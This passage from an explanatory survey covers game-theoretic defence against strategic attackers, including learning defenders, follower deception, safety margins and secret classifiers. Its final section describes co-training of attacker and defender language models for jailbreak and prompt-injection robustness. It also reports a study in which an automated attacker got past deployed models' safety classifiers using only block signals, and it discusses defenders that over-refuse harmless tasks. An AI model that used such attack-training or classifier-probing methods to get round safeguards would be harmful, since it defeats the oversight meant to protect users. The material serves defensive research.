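A defender may also have a limited budget. A bank's fraud team, for example, may be able to investigate only a certain number of payments a month. This defender can't guarantee low regret against every sequence of attacks, because she never knows whether to use her investigations now or save them. Fikioris and colleagues therefore set two more modest goals. The attacker should earn no more than he could by committing to his best plan, given both sides' budgets. The defender should also do well whenever the attacker keeps to one mixture of attacks for a long stretch.

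Their method uses calibrated forecasts. For example, over the many occasions when the defender predicts a 30 per cent chance of type A, about 30 per cent of the attacks should be of type A. Best-responding to calibrated forecasts gives low swap regret when there are no budgets. But a defender with a budget usually has a mixture of two actions as her best response, and the attacker can exploit errors in her forecasts unless they are right on average for each mixture she uses.

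The defender may still do badly, because two wrong forecasts can lead to the same cautious action and cancel each other out, so she never discovers an action that her budget allowed. Fikioris and colleagues add a second check on the forecasts, which gives errors about costs more weight when the budget is tight. The attacker's total gain over the benchmark and the defender's regret against a mostly steady attacker then grow only as about √T. But the defender has to learn after each round what every action would have earned and cost, and a bank can't always find out what a skipped investigation would have uncovered.

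### Finding the best exploitation

In a zero-sum game there isn't much to exploit, and the attacker can find it efficiently. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, bounded how far he can exceed the minimax value in total. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the defender uses multiplicative weights with m actions, the excess is at most

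(log m)/η + ηT/2.

The first term comes mainly from the time she takes to abandon actions that are bad against his minimax strategy. The second comes from her reacting one round late. He can exploit this delay by splitting his minimax mixture into two different mixtures and alternating between them, so that her latest adjustment always suits the previous round. With 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and η = 0.01, the bound is 230 + 50 = 280, or 0.028 a round. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows how an attacker can force losses of this order against a broad family of methods, with constants that depend on the game. A lower learning rate reduces the second term but raises the first.

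General-sum games are much harder for the attacker. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best possible payoff against a learner that uses multiplicative weights. (P = NP would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.) Their proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem in the game, so planning a profitable sequence of attacks means finding a good tour. They list some easier cases, including games with two actions per side and learners with short memories.

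Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this to mean-based methods in general, provided the methods react fast enough to changes in the totals. Their result holds even when the attacker can randomise in every round, although randomising makes a good one-off commitment easy to find. In zero-sum games, by contrast, he needs neither randomisation nor a long-term plan. If he best-responds to the defender's current probabilities in each round, his shortfall from the best possible sequence is no larger than the bound on her regret.

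The hardness results offer a defender little reassurance. They concern the best exploitation in specially constructed games with many actions, but an attacker needs only a profitable one. In the example above, playing Top for half the game and Bottom for the other half was enough. Not knowing the defender's payoffs may be a more serious obstacle for the attacker. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite results showing that a leader can't always approach even his Stackelberg value if he lacks information and the other player is strategic or noisy.

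### Pretending to have other aims

A defender who wants to lead has to learn the attacker's payoffs, and a patient attacker can mislead her. In the general-sum message game, she loses 1/2 a round to an honest attacker, who earns 3/4. If the attacker instead behaves as if a successful A earned him 4 and a successful B earned him 2, when the true values are 1 and 3, she settles on screening A with probability p = 2/3, which would make an attacker with the false payoffs indifferent between A and B. He then sends B, which gets through two-thirds of the time, so he earns 3 × 2/3 = 2 a round and she loses 2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

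The defender can't detect the lie, because an attacker who really had those payoffs might also send B at p = 2/3. Lying lowers his payoff only while she is learning, by at most 5/3 per round. Once she has settled, he gains an extra 5/4 in every round.

An attacker can mislead a defender who is learning his payoffs by pretending that his gains are exactly her losses, which makes the game look zero-sum. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that, in security games where the defender spreads guards over separate targets, a lie that leads her to play her minimax strategy is always among the attacker's best lies. She then gains nothing from learning, because she could have calculated that strategy without knowing anything about him.

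This is because she can always guarantee a loss no higher than the minimax value, here 4/3, so she will never settle on a defence that she expects to be worse. She must therefore screen whichever type he sends often enough to keep her loss down to 4/3, which means screening A at least two-thirds of the time if he sends A, or B at least a third of the time if he sends B. The minimax strategy screens both types at exactly these minimum rates, and he can then choose the one he really prefers.

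This also limits the damage, but only while the attacker keeps up the pretence. Gan and colleagues leave out attackers who drop it, since the defender would notice. An attacker planning a single large attack might not care about being noticed. If he had convinced the defender that he was interested only in B, she would hardly screen A, and she would probably lose 4 from a single A.

### Policies that anticipate the lie

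The defender errs by playing the best defence against whatever payoffs she infers. Gan and colleagues instead have her commit to a policy that specifies her defence for each set of payoffs she might infer. The attacker knows the policy and chooses which payoffs to imitate.

A small change in the defender's screening can remove the reward for a particular lie. Suppose that when the attacker seems to value A at 4 and B at 2, she screens A with probability 0.66 instead of 2/3. An attacker with those payoffs would now strictly prefer A, worth 1.36 to him, to B, worth 1.32. The liar must also send A to remain convincing, and his true gain is only 0.34, less than the 3/4 he would get by being honest. If the attacker really does have those payoffs, the change raises the defender's loss from 1.33 to 1.36.

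He could respond by pretending to value A at 3.9, so she needs a policy that covers every type he might imitate. For security games with a finite list of types, Gan and colleagues showed how to compute the best policy efficiently. They judge a policy by the share of her payoff against an honest attacker that it preserves in the worst case over types, after shifting payoffs so that none is negative. The best policy gives no type a reason to lie. For long or unknown lists, they suggest a rule of thumb. When an attacker with the inferred payoffs would be indifferent between several targets, she randomises which one he has to attack, favouring those that suit her. A liar then can't count on getting the target he wants, while an honest attacker loses nothing.

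In simulations with randomly generated attackers, ignoring deception usually hurt the defender very little. But when every list of attacker types included a zero-sum attacker, the other types could imitate him, and a defender who ignored deception did much worse. The best policy sometimes earned her nearly as much as she would have got against honest attackers, and the rule of thumb usually did better than ignoring deception but worse than the best policy.

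Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, studied the problem when the defender knows how common each type of attacker is. In their example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas. Half the poachers are choosy and strongly prefer area 1, while the rest are indifferent between the two areas. If poachers were honest about their type, the ranger would patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time against a choosy poacher, for a payoff of 1/2, and half the time against an indifferent one, for a payoff of 0. A choosy poacher does better by pretending to be indifferent, which reduces the ranger's average payoff from 1/4 to 0.

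She can fix this by patrolling area 1 slightly more than half the time whenever the poacher seems indifferent. A truly indifferent poacher then goes to area 2, and she loses only 0.005. A choosy poacher who wanted to seem indifferent would also have to go to area 2, where he expects to lose, so he prefers to be honest. Her average rises to 0.2475, whereas the best single patrol to use against every poacher would earn her 0.

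Outside security games, ignoring deception can reduce the leader's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor. Finding a good policy is also much harder. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee much more than the best payoff divided by the number of types. Gan and colleagues found that the problem becomes tractable when there are only a few types, or when the leader may randomise over outcomes and considers only policies under which the follower never gains by lying.

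A follower's deception can even help the leader when their interests partly agree. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each gains by defecting. If the follower pretends to prefer cooperating when the leader cooperates, the leader can safely commit to cooperating. The follower then cooperates to maintain the pretence, and each gets a payoff of −1 instead of −2.

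### When the attacker can lie only so much

Lying usually has some downside for the follower, which may limit how much he lies. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, November 2026) works out how the leader's regret depends on that limit. The leader designs incentives for a follower whose cost function depends on a number that only he knows. She estimates this number from noisy observations of his actions. He can distort his actions to shift her later estimates, but the expected sum of his squared distortions over T rounds, suitably scaled, must stay within a budget C.

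For a follower who plans reasonably well, they proved that the leader's worst-case regret is of order

max{ log T, min{C, T} }.

Even with no manipulation, noise leaves the defender with regret of about log T over T rounds. For a million rounds, that is about 14 times some constant. A manipulation budget of 1,000 raises her regret to the order of 1,000, which is still small per round. Her average regret shrinks as T grows unless the budget grows in proportion to T. No learning method can improve on this order, because if she could reliably tell two similar followers apart, one of them would gain by imitating the other.

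The leader can achieve this by correcting each observation for the effect of her current estimate and averaging the results. She doesn't need to know the budget.

Manipulation can also help a leader who learns badly. In one example, she relies only on the latest observation, and her estimate averages 0.462 times the true number. The follower wants her to believe the number is three times its true value, so he pushes her estimate upwards. With a tiny budget, he raises the average to 0.476, and her average regret falls from about 0.1461 to 0.1457. With a larger budget, her regret rises to 0.1546. The benefit is very small, and she could gain more by correcting her bias.

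The bound depends on the follower's later actions continuing to reveal the truth, so that an old lie fades as the defender averages in new observations. This needn't happen in the message game. Once the defender has settled on p = 2/3, the liar can send B in every round without lying again, because B is his true best response. A few early lies are then enough to increase her loss by 5/6 in every later round. She could keep testing lower values of p, where lying again would reduce his payoff. But if she tested p = 1/2 in one round out of ten, he would give up 1 in that round to keep an extra 5/4 in each of the other nine.

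## What is guaranteed when the attacker's picture of the defence is wrong?

An attacker rarely knows a defence exactly. He may have watched it a few times, guessed at it from the results of his own attacks, or relied on an outdated description. Some defences work however badly he misunderstands them, while others work only if he understands them fairly well.

In the zero-sum message game, the minimax strategy limits the defender's average loss to 4/3 whatever the attacker believes, but it doesn't let her benefit from his mistakes. For example, if he thinks she is tossing a fair coin, he will send A. A defender who knew this could screen A every time and lose nothing.

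She can do this only until he notices. Suppose he gives his belief in the fair coin the weight of ten past observations and updates it after each round. He prefers A while he thinks her chance of screening it is below 2/3, so he switches to B after about six rounds. She has then lost 6 × 4/3 = 8 less than she would have under minimax play. After he switches, she loses 2 a round, which is 2/3 more than under minimax play, so her advantage is gone after 12 more rounds. To keep it, she must return to the minimax mixture at about the time he switches, which requires knowing how fast he learns.

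A Stackelberg defence is more fragile. In the general-sum game, a successful A earns the attacker 1 and a successful B earns him 3. The defender's best commitment is to screen A with probability p = 1/4, and she loses 1/2 a round if he sends B. If he thinks p is 1/5, he expects 0.8 from A and 0.6 from B, so he sends A and she loses 3 a round. Any underestimate of p, however small, is enough to make him send A, and he has no reason to correct it because either type actually earns him 3/4 at p = 1/4.

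### Safety margins

The remedy is the same as for mistakes about his payoffs, which is to screen A a little more often. If she sets p = 1/4 + d, he still sends B unless he underestimates p by more than d, and she loses

2 × (1/4 + d) = 1/2 + 2d.

A margin of 0.1 raises the defender's loss from 0.5 to 0.7. Once d reaches 5/12, the margin is no better than minimax play, which limits her loss to 4/3 whatever the attacker wants or sees.

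If he misreads p by more than the margin d, he sends A and she loses 3 − 4d, which is 2.6 when d is 0.1. When he sends A exactly a third of the time, her average loss is 4/3 whatever she does, so any margin below 5/12 beats minimax play if he sends A less often than that. A wider margin makes misreadings that exceed it rarer, but it increases her loss in every round in which he reads her correctly.

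In games with more moves, the margin becomes a distance around the defender's true strategy. An, Kempe and colleagues, in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, describe an earlier method of this kind, RECON, which assumes that the attacker's belief lies within some distance of the truth. They object that RECON needs someone to choose the distance by hand and doesn't explain where the errors come from. They prefer to model how the attacker watches the defender.

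### Attackers who have watched only a few rounds

An and colleagues give the example of Los Angeles airport, where an attacker might drive round the entrances on 20 days to see which ones have checkpoints, then attack a week later. He sees only where the police were on those days, so he has to estimate the probabilities used to set the schedule.

The general-sum message game shows how much the number of observations can matter. Suppose the attacker watches n rounds, estimates p as the share of rounds in which the defender screened A, and sends whichever type then looks better, or B if they look equal. If the defender knows n, she can work out her best p.

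| Rounds he watches | Her best p | Her average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the attacker watches only one round, he sees the defender screen one type and sends the other. She can then do no better than the minimax strategy, so commitment gains her nothing. After 100 rounds, he makes the damaging mistake only about 2 per cent of the time. She then needs only a much smaller margin, so in this game she would prefer him to watch for longer.

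Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023, *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*) studied the general version of this problem, in which a leader plays one fixed mixed strategy and a follower responds to the observed frequencies of the leader's actions. For several kinds of game, they proved that the leader's shortfall after k rounds, relative to playing against a follower who knows the strategy, is at most of order 1/√k, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. They also constructed a game in which the leader needs about as many rounds as the bound implies.

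The limit is lower for strategies that involve less randomness, because a follower can learn them from fewer observations, and needs only one if the strategy has no randomness. Karabag and colleagues tested this on people interacting with a self-driving car in a simulator. The car did better with less random strategies, even though they would have been worse against people who knew its strategy in advance. Reducing randomness is good advice for a car that pedestrians need to understand, but much less so for the defender in the message game, who needs to be unpredictable.

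More observation doesn't always help the attacker, even in a zero-sum game. An and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets, worth 1 and 0.99. Their attacker starts with one imaginary observation of each target being guarded, then adds the real ones. After one real observation, he attacks the target he didn't see guarded, and the defender's best strategy loses 0.497 on average. After two, he may have seen each target guarded once, in which case he thinks they are equally likely to be guarded and attacks the one worth 1. The defender can exploit this by guarding that target about 61 per cent of the time, which reduces her average loss to 0.469.

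The advantage depends on knowing that he makes exactly two observations. An attacker who watched for months would learn that she neglects the other target and would attack it, and she would lose about 0.60. Against an attacker with unlimited observation, her best result is again 0.497.

An and colleagues also generated random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs from −100 to 100. They compared a defender who allowed for limited observation with one who used the standard Stackelberg strategy. When the attacker made five observations, the standard strategy earned 35.9 less than the best strategy, while planning for six observations earned only 1.9 less. Overestimating the number of observations was generally safer than underestimating it. When the attacker made ten observations, planning for one earned 41.0 less than the best strategy, while the standard strategy earned 26.2 less.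 Payoffs from the airport's dog patrols gave similar results.

The size of these gains depends heavily on the attacker's starting beliefs. In the usual settings for these experiments, he began as if he had already seen each of the five targets guarded 11 times. Ten real observations added little to these 55 imaginary ones, so he kept believing that the guard favoured no target, and the defender knew this. When he started from a more sensible guess, based on treating the game as zero-sum, her advantage was smaller. A defender who doesn't know an attacker's starting beliefs shouldn't count on gains of this size.

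### Attackers whose forecasts are right on average

*Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) assumes much less about how the attacker forms his beliefs. In each round the defender chooses a mixed strategy that the attacker can't see. He forecasts it, best-responds to his forecast, and afterwards sees either her strategy or the move she drew from it. His forecasts only have to be calibrated in a fairly weak sense. They can be badly wrong in any single round, but over all the rounds in which he sent A, his average forecast must be close to her average strategy in those rounds, and the same must hold for B.

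In the long run, the defender can get her Stackelberg value against such an attacker even though he is unsure, but she can't get more by confusing him.

Confusing him doesn't work if his forecasts are calibrated. In the general-sum game, he sends B only when he forecasts p to be at least 1/4, so his average forecast over the rounds in which he sends B is at least 1/4. If he is calibrated, her true average p in those rounds is also at least about 1/4, and she loses at least about 1/2 a round. By the same reasoning, her average p in the rounds in which he sends A is at most about 1/4, and she loses at least about 3 a round. Her overall average loss therefore can't stay below 1/2.

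The proof for larger games works in the same way. It is the argument by which low swap regret protects a learning defender, with the roles reversed. (Haghtalab and colleagues also show that their calibrated attackers have low swap regret.)

The other half of the result relies on a safety margin. Suppose she plays p = 1/4 + d in every round. Whenever he sends A, he must have forecast 1/4 or less, so his average forecast in those rounds is too low by at least d. Haghtalab and colleagues measure his calibration error as the size of such a gap multiplied by the share of rounds it affects. If this error is at most r, then

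(share of rounds in which he sends A) × d ≤ r,

and he sends A in at most a fraction r/d of the rounds.

The error shrinks as he gains experience. With one of the paper's forecasting methods, it falls roughly as 1/√T over T rounds. If r is exactly 1/√T, it is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. If she then uses a margin of 0.11, he sends A at most 9 per cent of the time, and her average loss is at most about 0.89. After a million rounds she can use a margin of 0.035, which limits A to 3 per cent of rounds and her average loss to about 0.64. If she keeps narrowing the margin, but more slowly than his error shrinks, her loss approaches 1/2.

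This calculation assumes that she knows where the boundary at 1/4 lies. If she doesn't know his payoffs, she has to find out from his behaviour:

1. She picks strategies at random. Around each one she tries several close neighbours, holding each fixed for many rounds and noting his most frequent response.
2. If the responses all agree, the strategy lies safely inside the region where that response is best for him.
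3. From each safe strategy, she searches for the one that serves her best while staying a set distance inside the region.
4. She tests the results again, then plays the best one for the rest of the game.

The method eventually reaches the Stackelberg value, but the guarantee improves very slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper bound on her average shortfall after T rounds falls as T^(−1/14), so halving it takes about 16,000 times as many rounds. The region she wants must also be wide enough to leave room for a margin, and she must know an upper bound on his calibration error to decide how long to hold each strategy.

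The attacker has to see what the defender did in every round. In the message game he can work this out, because if A is blocked she was screening A, and if A gets through she was screening B. In a game with ten targets, he learns only whether she was guarding the one he attacked.

### How quickly the attacker updates

The method above works best against an attacker whose forecasts are calibrated over every stretch of rounds, so he notices fairly soon when the defender changes her strategy. Many forecasters are calibrated only over the whole history, so they can ignore recent events.

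Suppose the defender has tossed a fair coin for 10,000 rounds to decide whether to screen A, and then screens A in each of the next 100 to see how the attacker responds. The attacker can keep forecasting a 1/2 chance that she screens A. His forecasts are badly wrong for those 100 rounds, but the average error over the whole history is only about half a percentage point. If he keeps the same forecast, his behaviour doesn't change, so she learns nothing from the experiment.

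The remedy is to make each experiment longer than the last. If this attacker's error over t rounds falls as 1/√t, a series of M experiments takes on the order of M² times as many rounds as it would against an attacker who adapts quickly, or about a hundred times as many for ten experiments.

This is slow, but a defender can need exponentially many rounds against attackers who merely have low regret over the whole history. The difference is that if an attacker's forecasts are nearly right on average over the first 1,000 rounds and over the first 2,000, they can't be far off on average over the second 1,000. Low regret over the same periods doesn't rule out bad play in the second 1,000 rounds, because an attacker who has done much better than any fixed action can then do badly for a long time before his total regret becomes positive.

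Every result in the calibrated model also assumes that the attacker responds honestly to his forecasts. If he sends A to mislead the defender about his payoffs, as in the previous section, his behaviour no longer reveals what he would do if he weren't trying to deceive.

### Keeping the classifier secret

A defender might hide her classifier to keep the attacker mistaken about it, since a mistaken attacker may attack less effectively. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied this for firms such as lenders that keep their scoring rules private. Applicants try to meet the rule but have to guess it from the results of people they know.

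They compare the same classifier f in two situations. In one the firm publishes f, and in the other applicants see m past decisions, learn an estimate f̂ from them, and change their features to satisfy f̂. The "price of opacity" is the difference in the firm's error rate:

price = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where the first entry is the rule in use and the second is the rule applicants respond to. A positive price means that the firm would have made fewer mistakes by publishing.

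A small error in the attacker's picture of the defence can have a large effect, as in the example of the school that counts books. The school wants to admit children from homes with more than 50 books, but it requires 100 because families will buy up to 49. Suppose families believe that the requirement is 95. The true and imagined rules disagree only about homes with 95 to 99 books, which may be very few. But families with 51 to 94 books buy just enough to reach 95, and those with 95 to 99 buy none, so the school rejects all of these children even though it wanted to admit them.

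An error in the other direction does less damage. If families believe the requirement is 105, those with 56 or more buy enough and get in. Only those with 51 to 55 give up, because they think they can't reach it.

Ghalme and colleagues call the affected group the enlargement set. It contains everyone whose decision depends on whether they respond to f or to f̂, and they proved that all of them would be accepted under the published rule and rejected under the hidden one. They also proved that the price of opacity is positive whenever

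P(enlargement set) > 2 × err(f, f).

Each person in the set gets a right decision when the rule is published and a wrong one when it is hidden, or the reverse. Those who get the wrong decision when it is published are part of err(f, f), so if the set is more than twice as large as that error, most of its members must get the wrong decision when the rule is hidden.

If most people in the set are unqualified, the price of opacity can be negative, because secrecy then keeps out mostly unqualified applicants whom the published rule would have let in. A firm may therefore gain from hiding a rule that would work badly if published.

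In a simulation, Ghalme and colleagues drew each applicant's feature from a standard normal distribution and counted those above 0 as qualified. Applicants were willing to raise their feature by up to 2, so a robust classifier should set its threshold near 2. The price of opacity was about 0.5 when applicants saw only a few past decisions. It levelled off near 0.3 at around 100 decisions, even though their estimates of the threshold were nearly correct by then. Nearly half the population lies between 0 and 2, and everyone in that range tries to move just past the estimated threshold, so an estimate that is slightly too low makes them all fail.

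A second test used 20,222 loan applications to the lending site Prosper, with the site's own risk scores as the correct answers. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when simulated applicants saw few past decisions, and by about 4 when they saw 4,096. When they saw few decisions, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have been approved under a published rule were turned down.

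Prosper's records also include a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could let each simulated applicant learn from her own contacts. One applicant would have been approved if she had not changed her application. But the site had refused nearly all of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details to fit what she thought it was, and was refused.

The comparison somewhat overstates the harm of secrecy, because the firm uses a classifier designed for people who know it. Ghalme and colleagues showed that a firm which could predict f̂ would face an ordinary learning problem. For example, a school that knew families believed the threshold was 95 could use that threshold. Secrecy hurts a firm's results because the firm usually doesn't know what people think its hidden rule is.

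When a firm knows what applicants believe about its decision rule, disclosing less than the full rule can help. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), applicants share a known set of beliefs about which rule is in use. The firm can narrow these beliefs by announcing a list of possible rules that includes the true one. For example, a lender might say that it doesn't consider collateral.

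In one example from Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of applicants are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and an unqualified applicant gives up 0.75 to look qualified. If the firm publishes its rule, which accepts only people who look qualified, every unqualified applicant pretends and gets in, so a third of the firm's decisions are wrong. Suppose the firm keeps that rule but says only that it uses either that one or one that accepts only people who look unqualified, and applicants think the two equally likely. As far as applicants can tell, looking qualified no longer raises their chances, so nobody changes how they look and every decision is right. Cohen and colleagues also proved that finding the best announcement is NP-hard when applicants can hold any beliefs.

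None of this shows that a defender can keep her rule hidden from an attacker who probes it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports that an automated attacker got past classifiers protecting deployed language models by seeing only whether the system blocked each input.

### People who respond to earlier rules

Universities often publish the previous year's admission thresholds, and applicants prepare for those. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* studies how many more mistakes a decision-maker makes when people respond to a weighted average of her past classifiers instead of the current one. Last round's classifier has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. People respond almost entirely to last round's classifier when γ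 is near 0, and weight all past classifiers almost equally when it is near 1.

The study assumes that the decision-maker doesn't randomise and that some rule on her list would judge everyone correctly if people responded to it. Even then, not publishing each rule can multiply her worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ). In other cases it can multiply that number by k, the greatest number of different starting points that people can make look the same. One of the study's methods limits the increase to a factor of roughly k/(1 − γ).

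Old rules delay the benefit of a correction. Suppose a decision-maker has long accepted people who submit form L, then discovers that she should accept only those who submit form R. A qualified person who can submit either will keep choosing L until R has more weight in the average. After n rounds of the new rule, the old one still has a weight of about γⁿ, so R overtakes L after 7 rounds if γ is 0.9 and after 69 if γ is 0.99. Until then, she can make a mistake in every round.

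The factor k comes from the information the decision-maker loses when applicants have to guess her rule. An applicant who knows that the current rule will reject every version of his application leaves it unchanged, so the decision-maker sees his true features and can learn from the mistake if he was qualified. An applicant who is guessing may change his features anyway, and the decision-maker then can't tell which of up to k original sets of features produced the version she sees.

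She can reduce the confusion by changing her rule less often. The study's method waits for a fixed number of mistakes before each update, about 12 for γ = 0.9 and 111 for γ = 0.99. By then, the current rule dominates the average. The method helps little when people never forget. The number of mistakes can then grow in proportion to the number of rules on her list, and it can be unlimited if people also occasionally choose a slightly worse option.

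These are worst cases for applicants whom the decision-maker often wants to accept. Nobody wants a spammer to succeed, so his wasted effort is no loss to the defender who runs the spam filter. But the defender shares the second problem, because an attacker with outdated beliefs about her filter gives her poor evidence of what he will do once he updates them.

### When the defender is the one who doesn't know

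In the examples above, the attacker is wrong about the defence. The defender may also be wrong about the attacker's payoffs. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) showed that a gap in knowledge of the payoffs can persist however long the two sides play, when both plan ahead.

The paper's two players know a list of possible games and the probability of each. One player knows which game they are playing. The other gets a hint that reveals the game with some probability below 1 and is otherwise a random draw from the list. Each then chooses a method for playing all the rounds. The paper studies equilibria in which neither player could do better in the long run by switching methods.

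The informed player can always reach her Stackelberg value in some equilibrium. She plays her best commitment in every round, while the other player uses a method with low swap regret, which leads him to best-respond without knowing the game. Neither can gain by switching, because he is already responding almost perfectly and she can't average more than her Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret.

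The less informed player has no such guarantee. For any imperfect hint, however good, there is a set of games in which no equilibrium gives that player the Stackelberg value on average.

The proof uses two games that look identical to the less informed player, here the defender, because only the attacker's payoffs differ. Her best commitment is different in each, so she needs to know which game she is in. But in both games, the attacker prefers the outcome she would aim for in the first. If she were ready to act on what his behaviour revealed, he would always behave as if they were playing the first game. Any pair of methods that gave her the Stackelberg value would therefore give him a reason to change his method.

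Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe equilibria in which the less informed player eventually becomes certain which game she is playing but can't use the knowledge, because a method that used it would have led the other player to hide the information. She can reach her Stackelberg value if she has outside signals that don't depend on his behaviour in the game and become more accurate over time. For a mail provider, such signals might come from a seized server or a spammer's sales records.

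The theorem proves that such games exist but does not show that they are common, and it assumes that one player knows the game perfectly. If both players start with some uncertainty, the better-informed one can lose the advantage. In one example, the player with the worse hint learns in the first round which of two games they are playing, because one of her moves earns between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other. The other player's payoffs are the same in both games, so he learns nothing from his own results.

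This doesn't contradict the result for calibrated attackers. In that setting, the defender also starts without knowing the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker best-responds to his forecasts even when he would gain by misleading the defender.

### What each guarantee needs

| Assumption | What follows | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The defender plays the minimax mixture with hidden draws | In both message games, an average loss of at most 4/3, whatever the attacker believes | Unlisted attacks, wrong loss values, visible draws, or rounds that affect later ones |
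| The attacker underestimates p by no more than d | In the general-sum game, a loss of at most 1/2 + 2d | A larger misreading, or wrong estimates of his payoffs |
| He responds to the frequencies he has observed of a fixed strategy | For several kinds of game, a shortfall of order 1/√k at most after k rounds | Strong prior beliefs, or a strategy that changes while he is watching |
| He best-responds to calibrated forecasts | The Stackelberg value in the long run | Deliberate deception, too few rounds, or no known limit on his calibration error |
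| Applicants learn a hidden classifier from past decisions | More errors than under a published one, if the enlargement set exceeds twice the published rule's error | A firm that can predict what applicants will believe |
| People respond to a fading average of past classifiers | Up to about k/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes, ignoring logarithms | Memories that don't fade, or a list with no perfect rule |
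| One player knows the payoffs, the other doesn't, and both plan ahead | The Stackelberg value for the informed player in some equilibrium, but in some games never for the other | Outside evidence about the payoffs, or an informed player who doesn't plan ahead |

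## Do defences trained against a learning attacker hold up?

The guarantees in earlier sections need a complete list of attacks, known payoffs, or an attacker who responds predictably. Developers of language models can rarely count on any of these, and many now try co-training instead, in which they train an attacking model and a defending model against each other. They hope that a defence trained against a learning attacker will also withstand the attackers it faces after release.

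The evidence is mixed. Co-trained defences do much better against the attackers they trained with, and usually better against other published attacks. Few researchers have tested finished defences against a new attacker, and attack success rates in those tests range from below 1 per cent to above 92 per cent.

### One round of co-training

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a typical round between two openly available language models, with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and the smaller Phi-4-mini as the defender.

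1. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, or 1,536 in all.
2. The defender answers every attack.
3. A third model, the judge, marks each answer as harmful or not.
4. A training program adjusts the attacker so that it writes more attacks like those that worked. Steps 1 to 4 then run a second time.
5. The defender trains on up to 64 successful attacks, learning to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer. It also trains on up to 32 harmless requests, learning to prefer a helpful answer to a refusal.
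6. Every four rounds, a separate test on 56 harmless requests checks whether the defender has started refusing too much.

The attacker's update compares attacks on the same request. Let rᵢ be 1 if attack i succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average of the 16 results and σ is their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the successes more likely and the failures less so. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request. An attacker that hardly ever wins therefore has very little to learn from.

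The harmless requests matter because without them a defender could win every round by refusing everything. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, uses payoffs that discourage this. The defender gets 1 for completing the user's task safely, −0.2 for staying safe but failing the task, and −1 if the attack succeeds. The attacker gets 1 for a success and 0.05 for a properly formed attempt that fails. Since the two payoffs don't add up to a constant, the game is general-sum.

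Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, removed the reward for progress on the user's task. The share of tasks their agent completed under attack fell from 83 to 49 per cent. The attacks' success rate also rose, from 4 to 12 per cent.

The same problem affects separate filters that screen requests before the model sees them. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) train such a filter on harmful and harmless requests disguised in the same ways, so that it can't just learn to block anything disguised. The filter let through 80 per cent of the harmless requests in a difficult test, compared with 59 per cent when the harmless requests in training were undisguised and 25 per cent when training included no harmless requests.

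A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a defender does very little. Zhang and colleagues tried out a defender from Lifelong Safety Alignment, an earlier co-training project, on their own tasks. Attacks succeeded only 2.4 per cent of the time, but it completed just 7.6 per cent of the tasks when nobody was attacking. (Its designers had trained it for conversation, so this wasn't a fair test of their work.)

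### Three ways to test the result

The easiest test of a finished defence uses the attacker it was trained against. A harder test uses a fixed set of attacks that were absent from training. The hardest uses a new attacker optimised against the defence, which stays unchanged. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues examined failed this last kind of test.

A fall in the attacker's success rate during training is weak evidence that the defender is robust. Over ten rounds of co-training in Yang and colleagues' CODEL, the rate fell from 29 to 3 per cent. In a control run that replaced the learning attacker with a fixed set of attacks, it fell faster, to 4.5 per cent after three rounds and eventually to zero, but the resulting defender was weaker. Attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, succeeded 9.7 per cent of the time against it, compared with 4.2 per cent against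 the co-trained defender.

**Unseen attacks.** Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (*CHASE*, 2026) gave their attacker no examples of jailbreaks and let it find its own. They then tested the defender, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on five published attack methods it hadn't trained against. They scored each response 0 if the model refused, and otherwise closer to 1 the more specific and convincing the harmful answer was.

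| | Average score on the five methods | Total cut | Cut from the round before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.479 | | |
| After round 1 | 0.272 | 43% | 43% |
| After round 2 | 0.162 | 66% | 40% |
| After round 3 | 0.115 | 76% | 29% |

The defender learnt something general. When Markasserithodi and colleagues trained it for one round on attacks from PAIR, one of the five methods, the score for PAIR fell much further, by 87 per cent on one set of requests, but the average over all five methods fell by only 29 per cent.

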